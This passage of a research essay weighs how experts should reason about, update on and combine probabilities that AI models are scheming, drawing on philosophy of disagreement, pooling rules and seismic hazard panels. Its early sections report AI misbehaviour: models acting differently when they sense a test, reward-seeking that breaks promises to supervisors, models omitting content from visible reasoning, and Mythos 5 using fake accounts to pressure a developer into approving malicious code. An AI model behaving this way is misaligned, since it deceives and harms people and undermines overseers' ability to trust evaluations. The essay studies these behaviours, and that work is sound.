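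This makes the optimist's 30% harder to defend if the optimist assumed that models rarely notice tests. But it doesn't establish the pessimist's 90%. A model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and a sincere model could do either. A schemer also needs to know when it is *not* in a test. If Mythos 5.2 is just as suspicious in ordinary use, a scheming version of it might never risk misbehaving. We therefore need to compare the 96% with the rate outside tests.

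Anthropic's figures on the same model come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, internal readings linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit. The readings also come from interpretability tools, so anyone who uses them as evidence about N already relies on a weak form of I.

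A small experiment did measure the direction and the size. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

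These rates give a rough idea of how much evidence a clean run provides. If the runs are independent, a model that cheats as often as Fable 5.2 has about a 1 in 64 chance of ten clean runs without the extra line and nearly a 1 in 2 chance with it. Ten clean runs in an obvious test would therefore be very weak evidence that a model doesn't cheat. Taking shortcuts is not scheming, and peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, the work shows that researchers can measure part of what the optimist and the pessimist disagree about.

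During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Both organisations saw the same good behaviour, but they differ over how probable it would be from a badly aligned model.

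Bad behaviour can also be read in two ways. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, so an optimist might say that it never meant to harm anyone. In their investigation for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that its justifications for this belief were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of failed alignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This advice seems right for alignment in general, but the behaviour is weaker evidence of scheming, because a schemer would have behaved well in an evaluation.

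Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of these problems. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems shared on the social network X, and found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. But the count includes behaviour that is not scheming, such as openly disregarding instructions, and the rise may partly reflect more people giving AI agents more to do. The count would also miss any scheming that users did not notice.

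### How the two camps might read the 2026 findings

The optimist has some evidence that doesn't come from behavioural tests. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that this reasoning should have revealed scheming by now. Models such as DeepSeek R1 know a lot about AI training, can reason through many steps, and sometimes cheat to get reward. Yet their written reasoning in ordinary training shows no sign of scheming, even in a version that nobody had trained to make its reasoning look harmless.

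The argument is fairly strong for those models, because they could do little hard thinking without writing it down, but it is weaker for newer ones. According to 凤凰网's report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Clean reasoning from GPT-6 Astra should therefore shift the pessimist's view less than clean reasoning from DeepSeek R1 did.

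The pessimist can point to an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of doing what its developers want. Both goals usually lead to the same behavior, so the researchers separated them artificially. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which the preferences are reversed. Then they gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

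With a version from early in o3's training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. With a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

A pessimist would probably take this as support for the 90% in the example above. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that seeks reward may do well on alignment tests, so a good score doesn't distinguish it from a robustly aligned model. An optimist could reply that wanting a high score is different from planning to gain power. The experiment can't settle this, because its definition of reward-seeking covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, and only the second kind resembles a schemer.

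Some invented numbers show what follows for N. Suppose the optimist gives 70% to the model being aligned, 25% to it wanting reward for its own sake, and 5% to scheming, while the pessimist gives 15%, 5% and 80%. Both agree that the result is ten times as probable if the model seeks reward for either reason. The optimist's credence in scheming rises to 14% and the pessimist's to 92%. But the optimist now gives 68% to the model wanting reward for its own sake, so most of the effect of the evidence goes to an explanation other than scheming. (Under the wider definition in *Training Natural Schemers*, some of that 68% might count as scheming too.)

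The result may also not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. An optimist might conclude that the effect is peculiar to o3, while a pessimist might reply that Olmo 3 is less capable or had less reinforcement learning. Both explanations are reasonable, but either would have been more convincing if someone had offered it before seeing the result.

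Researchers may soon be able to make such predictions in advance. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to measure the training pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that people can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. It bears on the dispute over the counting argument, which came down to how strong different training pressures are. If both camps accepted its measurements, they could agree on a likelihood ratio. They could still disagree about whether pressures measured in today's training runs will hold in much more capable models.

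### Interpretability

Similar disagreements can arise over I. Many researchers have thought that individual neurons, the basic units of a network, mix unrelated concepts, which would make them hard to interpret. Suppose a new study found that 90% of the neurons in one model each had one main function.

Someone optimistic about I would see this as a reason to expect that tools can read stronger models too. Someone with Nanda's doubts could accept the result and ask about the other 10%. If a deceptive behaviour used 20 neurons and each had an independent 90% chance of being readable, the chance that all 20 were readable would be only 12%. But a tool might not need all of them, since a few readable neurons could be enough to raise an alarm.

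How much such a result would matter depends on how I is worded. It would be good evidence that interpretability will help somewhat with stronger models, but few people doubt that. It would be much weaker evidence that tools will catch nearly every deceptive model, because researchers would be fairly likely to find readable neurons either way. Testing the tools on models in which researchers had planted deception would give better evidence about this stronger claim.

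### Forecasting one's own change of mind

People could avoid some of these arguments by saying in advance how they would respond to evidence. In his January 2025 essay *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt tried to do this for his estimate of about 25% for scheming. He wanted to know how much of his uncertainty would be gone by various points in the future, or whether his estimate would hardly change.

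The rules of probability limit what such a forecast can look like. If S is scheming and E₁ to Eₖ are all the possible results, then

$$P(S) = P(E_1)\,P(S \mid E_1) + \dots + P(E_k)\,P(S \mid E_k)$$

As with Alice's estimates of catastrophe, the possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, must average to today's credence. Someone at 25% who expects to learn the answer eventually should see a one-in-four chance of ending at 100% and a three-in-four chance of ending at 0%. If they instead see a 20% chance of rising to 65%, their credence must average 15% in the remaining cases. Anyone who expects to become less worried on average should already be less worried. A forecast like Greenblatt's can add an estimate of how far the credence is likely to move.

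Nobody can score the 25% estimate until AIs that could replace top human experts exist and someone establishes whether they are scheming. But since January 2025, someone who started at 25% has had reasons to move in both directions. Written reasoning without signs of scheming was a reason to lower the estimate, and the growth of reward-seeking in o3 was a reason to raise it, at least for people who expect reward-seeking to lead to scheming.

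As models get better at recognising tests (evaluation awareness), people who rely on those tests should expect to stay close to their present credences, whatever those are. If someone has a 25% credence that a model is a schemer, and a schemer would pass a test 30% of the time while other models always would, the test should change that credence by an average of 26 percentage points. A pass would lower it to 9%, and a failure would raise it to 100%. If a schemer would pass 90% of the time, the average change is less than 4 points, because a pass lowers the credence only to 23% and a failure is very unlikely.

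Researchers could still learn something about each other by writing down these probabilities before a test. Suppose the pessimist says beforehand that a schemer would pass 90% of the time, then says 99% after the model passes. Unless something else about the test has come to light, others could reasonably suspect the pessimist of protecting a conclusion, as Karger and colleagues thought had happened in the tournament.

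## Should experts' probabilities be combined into one number?

Even after seeing the evidence, the optimist might put the probability that a model is scheming at 5% and the pessimist at 80%, and a developer would still have to choose a method. The developer could pool the probabilities, which means combining them into one number with a formula. The pooled number might depend less on any one person's worldview. But the formula gives neither the optimist nor the pessimist a reason to change their estimate, and different formulas give different numbers.

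### Moving towards a peer

Philosophers call it "peer disagreement" when equally good judges reach different conclusions. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own. In his main example, two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging horse races disagree, one confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did. Suppose the first friend stays 70% sure of being right each time they disagree. After 21 disagreements, that friend would be about 97% sure of having been right more often than the other, without learning who won any of the races. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that each friend should think the two of them equally likely to be right. As Kelly (2010) describes the result, both should become agnostic about which horse won until they have more evidence.

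David Christensen, who also favours moving towards peers, adds that people must explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The pessimist can't dismiss the optimist by saying that anyone who gives scheming 5% has misread the evidence. In one of Christensen's cases, two friends work out their shares of the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend may reasonably trust the lower answer. Elga agrees, because that friend would have said beforehand that an answer that seemed insane was probably wrong. But the first friend loses this advantage if each finds the other's answer insane and each has been right in about half of their past disputes of this kind. Disputes about N may be closer to this second case, since neither camp takes the other's numbers very seriously and nobody has a record of which camp was right in the past.

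Thomas Kelly disagreed with Elga. In a 2005 passage that Elga quotes, Kelly says that when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, who is more reasonable typically depends on whose conclusion the evidence supports. On this view, if the evidence supports 25% for scheming, someone at 25% need not move halfway to someone at 0.1%. This may be right, but it gives little help to people who can't tell which of them has read the evidence correctly. Elga points out that the horse race argument holds even if the first friend is the better judge, because comparing answers gives neither friend any evidence of that.

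A simpler version of Elga's view says that people should move exactly halfway to a peer's credence. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that anyone who believes this view has to become less sure of it, because not everyone believes it.

Elga's own version may not apply to the optimist and the pessimist. He describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether people have souls and whether rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of it. So Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is, and doesn't count her as a peer on this subject. Ann also can't set all these questions aside and judge Beth neutrally, because too little of her ethical outlook would be left to judge with.

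Disagreements about N come in clusters too. The pessimist may also think the optimist is wrong about training, counting arguments and clean tests. This reasoning could become an excuse for listening only to allies, but Elga says it applies only to very deep disagreements. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study probably had enough common ground that each should have moved further toward the other's estimates. A developer with no settled view can't use Ann's reasoning to discount either side.

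### What Aumann's theorem assumes

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to make this debate unnecessary. *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that two people must give a statement the same probability if they started from the same prior, each updated it correctly on whatever they learned, and their current probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The two people don't need to have seen the same evidence.

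The optimist and the pessimist started from different priors, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Even when people share a prior, the theorem doesn't imply that they should average their probabilities. Suppose two researchers both start at 20% for scheming, and each privately runs an independent test whose result is four times as probable if the model is scheming. Each arrives at 50%. When they compare numbers, each can work out that the other also found evidence, so both should move to 80%, whereas averaging would leave them at 50%. Averaging makes more sense when people have judged the same evidence differently, which is closer to the situation with N.

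### Two kinds of average

Leaving aside rules for combining ranges, such as Dempster's and Yager's, the simplest method is linear pooling, which averages the probabilities. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies n people's odds together and takes the nth root:

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_n}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{odds}_{\text{geometric}} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

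If two experts give probabilities of 5% and 80%, linear pooling gives 42.5%. The other rule takes the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1 to 19 and 4 to 1. That mean is √(4/19), or about 0.46, which is a probability of about 31%. Both rules can give some experts more weight than others.

The choice of pooling method can change which approach ranks higher. In the earlier comparison, RLHF scores 0.6 times the probability of N, and a rival that doesn't need N scores 0.50. The rival scores higher with either pooled number above. If Belrose and Pope's 0.1% replaces the optimist's 5%, linear pooling puts the probability of scheming at 40%, so RLHF scores 0.36 and still ranks below the rival, but the geometric mean puts it at about 6%, so RLHF scores 0.56 and ranks above it.

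One argument for the geometric mean is that it satisfies external Bayesianity, which means that pooling people's probabilities and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating each person's probability and then pooling. Evidence is shared in this sense if everyone agrees on its likelihood ratio. The table uses the earlier evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, which took the optimist from 5% to 50% and the pessimist from 80% to 98.7%.

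| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 93% | 74% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 90% | 90% |

With linear pooling, the combined probability depends on whether the developer consults the two experts before or after the experiment, because the weights stay equal. The pessimist had considered such a result about eight times as probable as the optimist had, so the experiment is a reason to trust the pessimist more. If the weights change to 11% for the optimist and 89% for the pessimist, updating and then pooling gives 93%, the same as pooling and then updating.

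The geometric mean has a different fault. Its result can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the optimist gives 90% to the model being aligned, 5% to it being misaligned without scheming, and 5% to scheming, while the pessimist gives 2%, 18% and 80%. If we take the geometric mean for each possibility and scale the results to add up to 100%, scheming gets 47%. If we first merge the other two possibilities into "not scheming", scheming gets 31%, even though neither person's probability of scheming has changed. Linear pooling gives 42.5% either way. In 1984, the statistician Christian Genest proved that with three or more possibilities, essentially the only rules that avoid both faults are those that adopt one person's probabilities and ignore everyone else's.

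Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean for combining people's overall judgements, and it has outperformed linear pooling in at least two large comparisons. They recommend linear pooling for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true. Probabilities for N fit both descriptions, since each is someone's overall judgement and they differ partly because experts hold rival theories of what training produces.

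### Pool first or multiply first?

A method's score is the product of its assumptions' probabilities, so a developer also has to decide whether to pool the experts' scores or to pool their probabilities for each assumption and then multiply. Suppose a method needs assumptions A and B, and each expert treats them as independent. One expert gives each assumption a probability of 0.9, for a score of 0.81, and the other gives each 0.1, for a score of 0.01.

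| | Pool the scores | Pool each assumption, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17 | 0.25 |

If both experts score a rival method at 0.30, the rival loses when we average the scores and wins under the other three procedures.

The two linear results differ because A and B are not independent for someone who trusts both experts equally. If A turned out to be true, the first expert would look much more reliable, and the probability of B would rise from 0.5 to 0.82. The probability that both are true is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Multiplying the two averages repeats the mistake of ignoring correlations between assumptions, even though neither expert made it.

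Pooling each assumption can reverse a ranking that both experts share. Suppose another rival rests on a single assumption, to which the first expert gives 0.70 and the second 0.005. Both experts score the original method higher, at 0.81 and 0.01. But the rival's pooled score is 0.35, which is higher than the 0.25 the original method gets when its assumptions are pooled. Averaging the experts' overall scores for each method can't reverse a shared ranking, because a method that every expert scores higher also has a higher average.

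A similar gap appears in real estimates from Carlsmith's ten reviewers. Multiplying their median probabilities for his six premises gives about 10%, but the median of their overall estimates was 2.75%.

### A headline of 1.6%

In 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. It estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if people build AGI, and said a figure below 3% would be a reason for a major change of direction. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued for about 1.6% in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

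Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten and two related forums, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The respondents gave probabilities for six stages adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilisations, and generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each forecast took one respondent's answer at random for each stage and multiplied the six together. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds of these forecasts.

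When answers are multiplied together, a single low one greatly reduces the product. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave that unchanged. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The same survey gives very different results under other procedures, as figures from Bates's essay and later discussion show.

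| Procedure | Geometric mean of odds | Linear pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the answers for each stage, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then pool (Bates's method) | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool | 2.3% | 17.3% |

When Bates asked directly for an overall probability, the average answer was 23.2%. Only the geometric mean of products is below the Future Fund's 3%.

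Readers criticised the use of the geometric mean of odds. One described a bet that pays out only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. The chance of winning is therefore equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so the right probability to bet with is their average, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. Someone who used it would turn down a chance to win $80 or lose $20, which is a good bet at 25%.

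Bates replied that the spread of forecasts matters more than any average of them. But the spread doesn't support the conclusion either, because it shows how often randomly mixed estimates multiply to a low number, not the probability that the risk is low. It also depends on who responded.

Mixing different people's answers also assumes that each person's answers on different stages are independent. Bates found some correlations but judged them too weak to matter much. Yet with linear pooling, keeping each person's answers together raises the result from 9.6% to 17.3%, so people who were optimistic about one stage must have tended to be optimistic about others. The 1.6% result also depended on a few extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each stage.

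If someone trusted all 42 people equally and accepted the six stages, 17.3% would be the best of these numbers to bet on. It is close to the 15% that the essay argues against.

### Earthquakes and nuclear power stations

Engineers have long pooled experts' probabilities to estimate earthquake hazards. Large earthquakes are rare in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, so experts can interpret the limited evidence very differently. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each studied the whole region and estimated how often the ground at dozens of nuclear power stations would shake harder than various levels. Livermore questioned its experts individually, while EPRI put its earth scientists into teams and had its own analysts model the ground motion.

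The studies' mean hazard estimates differed significantly at most sites, while their medians were much closer. The discrepancy had consequences for policy, and several follow-up studies failed to explain it fully. In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US Department of Energy (DOE) and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend better methods. The committee concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that such differences come from procedure rather than science. A National Academies panel that reviewed the committee's work noted that competent specialists had produced the discrepancies from the same or similar data.

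One Livermore expert, identified as AE5, had a large effect. DOE's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) divides Livermore's median hazard at each nuclear site by EPRI's, for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. The last column below shows the standard deviation of these ratios divided by their mean, a rough measure of how much they vary from site to site.

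| | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AE5 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 2.76 | 0.99 |
| Without AE5 | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.71 | 1.01 |

Without AE5, the two studies almost agree about the typical site.

For ranking alignment methods, it also matters whether the two studies put the sites in the same order. The orders would have been identical if Livermore's hazard had been 1.67 times EPRI's at every site, but the ratio varied a great deal between sites. Removing AE5 brought the studies' overall levels closer together but left the relative spread unchanged, so it probably did little to make the orders more alike.

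These ratios give little reason to expect that experts who disagree about levels will agree about rankings, though they don't show how many sites changed rank between the two studies. A site with a hundred times another's hazard would probably rank above it in both studies, but two sites with similar hazards could easily swap.

Regulators needed numbers before the dispute was settled. DOE's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) combined the two studies for DOE sites and based the result on their medians, which were the most stable results. Livermore questioned its experts again to improve their estimates of uncertainty, and in 1994 the NRC planned to use the updated hazard estimates for 69 sites.

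Budnitz and colleagues advised analysts to represent the range of views that the informed technical community can support, and how much credibility each view deserves, rather than expect experts to agree on one correct interpretation. For the hardest questions, a panel of experts works with a facilitator. Each expert first evaluates all the competing views, then advises on what the community as a whole thinks. The facilitator tries to create conditions in which it is appropriate to weight the experts equally, but can weight them unequally. The sponsors of Budnitz and colleagues' committee warned that rigidly equal weights can let one outlier determine the final hazard estimate. According to the NRC, the resulting process has four levels of increasing complexity and cost.

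Alignment researchers could copy much of this. A structured panel would probably give steadier numbers than one assessor whose estimates change with mood. But such a panel is designed to describe the opinion of an informed community, so if most of that community shared a worldview, the ranking would reflect it. Giving outliers less weight is also risky when nobody can check who is right. Belrose and Pope's 0.1% for scheming looks like an outlier beside Carlsmith's 25%, but it might be typical on a panel of people who doubt that AI systems will have goals of their own.

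### Weighting experts by their record

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed a method that relies less on a facilitator's judgement. It weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each seed question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

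These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the ranges in proportions of about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Call these proportions p₁ to p₄, and call the actual proportions over n questions s₁ to s₄. Cooke measures the mismatch by

$$T = 2n \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least as large as the observed one by chance. Cooke multiplies it by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges, and the product sets the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold get no weight.

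Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, five true answers fall into each of the two middle ranges, so T is 2.1 and the calibration score is about 0.55. The second expert is overconfident. Three true answers fall below the lowest value, three above the highest, and two in each middle range, so T is 15 and the score is about 0.002. Before any reward for narrow ranges, the first expert gets about 300 times the weight of the second.

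Analysts have used the method for subjects such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. It has often done better than equal weights, although researchers dispute how much of the advantage remains on questions not used to set the weights.

Seed questions need to test the same skill as the real question. The settled questions from the 2022 tournament would make poor seed questions for long-term risk, because accuracy on them was almost unrelated to people's long-term estimates. For assumption I, an analyst could create better seed questions by planting deception in test models and asking researchers in advance what share of those models a particular tool will catch.

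Seed questions for N could ask how often a model will cheat with and without a line in the prompt saying it is in a test, as in peralice's experiment. Someone who predicted these rates well would show a good understanding of how current models behave in tests. But no seed question can yet test whether that person could tell a sincere model from a schemer, because nobody knows the right answers.

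## Do ranges of probability do better than single numbers?

If nobody can tell whose probability for N is right, a developer could keep the whole range of probabilities instead of combining them into one. An imprecise credence is a degree of belief expressed as a set or range of probabilities. Its defenders think it suits thin or conflicting evidence better than a single number. Critics reply that people with imprecise credences make bad choices, can become less certain whatever the evidence shows, and in the worst case can't learn from evidence at all.

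### Why use a set?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the standard version, in which a set of probability functions represents a person's beliefs. Each function gives every statement a single probability and obeys the usual rules. A statement's lower and upper values are the lowest and highest probabilities the functions give it. If the values for scheming are 5% and 80%, those for no scheming are 20% and 95%. When evidence arrives, the person updates each function separately. Philosophers often picture the set as a committee whose members all have precise opinions.

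Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against such sets but gives one of the best examples of why people want them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Any exact answer seems silly, and more computation wouldn't help. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that in such cases a definite number could be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley considered lack of information the most important reason for imprecision, and the philosopher James Joyce called imprecise credences the proper response to unspecific evidence.

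Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows how imprecision might affect choices. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. Many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. A range does fit. Red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so in both cases these people have picked the bet with known odds. (They may also just suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, and some experiments find the pattern less common than its fame suggests.)

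On the imprecise view, heads has a probability of exactly 50% for Scott Alexander's fair coin and a range from 0% to 100% for his coin with an unknown bias. Someone who prefers single numbers can assign 50% to both coins and still distinguish them by how far new evidence would move each credence. But that difference doesn't explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the fair coin today.

Ranges can also come from precise numbers. An assessor who has credences in N and I but no idea how the two are related can still say that

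$$\max\big(0,\; P(N) + P(I) - 1\big) \;\le\; P(N \wedge I) \;\le\; \min\big(P(N),\, P(I)\big)$$

With credences of 0.7 for N and 0.5 for I, representation engineering scores between 0.2 and 0.5. This range follows from those two credences alone. The scores in the first worked example, 0.35 and 0.45, both fall within it, but to get either one the assessor also had to judge how likely N is given I.

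### One undecided person or several confident ones

A range of 5% to 80% for scheming could describe one person who has little idea what to think, or two people with settled views, one at 5% and the other at 80%. The width of a range is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence there is. For example, if two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin is biased towards heads or tails, the range is wide because the evidence conflicts.

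Levi argued that one person can be in conflict in the same way as a group, and that a set of probabilities can represent both. But he also wanted the set to include every mixture of the probability functions in it, and a mixture can contradict something a panel agrees on. Two experts can both treat assumptions A and B as independent, but an even mixture of their views usually won't, as in the earlier pooling example.

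With a panel, it is also important to keep each expert's full set of probabilities, not only the range for each assumption. Suppose one expert gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, and the other gives A 0.1 and B 0.9. Both score a method that needs A and B at 0.09. A developer who recorded only "0.1 to 0.9" for each assumption would calculate a range of 0.01 to 0.81 for the method's score, and would not know that the experts agreed about it.

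An undecided person who gives a range may need more evidence. When a range instead covers the estimates of two confident people who have read the same evidence, they need to find out why they read it differently. The developer should not report their disagreement as if each had said "I don't know".

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that no sensible rule tells people with imprecise credences how to act. Suppose someone cares only about money and has a credence of 10% to 80% that it will rain tomorrow. They know that they are about to be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

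- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. Nobody with a single credence would refuse both, because Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%. But if someone's credence is a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A can be anywhere from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B anywhere from −$7.50 to $10. It then seems reasonable to refuse either one, and therefore to refuse both.

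Elga rejects several solutions. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, but a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to them. Evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 45% should also be too vague to support a price of exactly $45. Or the range might narrow whenever the person acts, so that refusing Bet A leaves them at 60% or above and they accept Bet B. But then someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence. Elga also rejects rules that require people to stick to a plan or avoid bad sequences of choices, because Bet B's payoffs are the same whether or not the person has already refused Bet A, and this person cares only about payoffs.

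Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that he had missed one rule, under which people judge each option by its lowest expected value across their set of probabilities. Someone who follows this rule and thinks ahead will realise that refusing Bet A would lead them to refuse Bet B too, while accepting Bet A would lead them to accept both and gain a certain $5. Strangely, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, even under rules that permit refusing both bets.

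Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't help much with N. As he points out, it requires everyone to have a sharp credence, but not the same one. The optimist at 5% and the pessimist at 80% already meet that requirement, so the argument gives a developer no reason to replace a panel's range with any particular number. Carr (2019) defends a version of sharp credences that is closer to how many experts talk about N, in which people have a single credence but are unsure whether it is the one the evidence supports.

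### When learning widens the range

Another objection concerns dilation, in which an observation widens a person's range whatever its result. Evaluation awareness provides an example. Suppose an assessor's credence that a model is scheming is exactly 25%, and the assessor is about to see whether the model remarks that it may be in a test. A model that isn't scheming would make the remark half the time. The assessor doesn't know how often a schemer would. The rate could be as low as 20% if a schemer keeps quiet to avoid suspicion, or as high as 80% if it is very alert to tests. The table shows the credence in scheming at these two extremes.

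| | If schemers make the remark 20% of the time | If schemers make the remark 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25% | 25% |
| After the model makes the remark | 12% | 35% |
| After the model says nothing | 35% | 12% |

Either way, the assessor goes from exactly 25% to a range of 12% to 35%. This can undo a ranking. In the earlier comparison, RLHF scores 0.45 before the test and ranks below a rival at 0.50. After the test, its score ranges from 0.39 to 0.53, so it is no longer clear which ranks higher.

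Roger White, who also defended uniqueness, thinks this shows something is wrong with imprecise credences. If the assessor knows the range will be 12% to 35% tomorrow whatever happens, it should apparently be 12% to 35% today.

The table suggests the reply that the two outcomes leave the same range but different beliefs, because the assumption that gives 12% after one outcome gives 35% after the other. Under each assumption, the possible future credences still average to 25%. An assessor with a single best guess of 50% for schemers would have stayed at 25% and called the remark uninformative, although it is informative in a direction that the assessor doesn't know. The wider range accurately reflects a question that the test raised but did not answer. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* also shows that a much broader class of theories than imprecise credences allows this kind of loss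 of opinion.

### When learning does nothing

Belief inertia is a more serious problem. Someone who wanted to assume nothing about scheming might start with a range of 0% to 100%. Suppose researchers then find ten independent pieces of evidence for scheming, each with a likelihood ratio of 19. The range includes a starting probability of about one in a hundred trillion, which all ten pieces together raise to only 5%. For any final probability above 0% and below 100%, the range includes a starting probability that the evidence would move there, so the range stays at 0% to 100% however much evidence comes in.

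Joyce accepts this because he thinks someone who knows nothing about a subject also doesn't know how evidence should change their mind about it. Walley was not troubled by it either, because ranges that stop a little short of 0% and 100% can still lead to useful conclusions. A range of 5% to 80%, for example, narrows to between 95% and 99.9% after two such pieces of evidence.

Leaving out the extremes is not always enough, however. Aron Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves this for a coin of unknown bias. Suppose each committee member acts as if they had already seen the coin land heads α times and tails β times. After n real flips with y heads, that member's probability of heads on the next flip is

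$$\frac{\alpha + y}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

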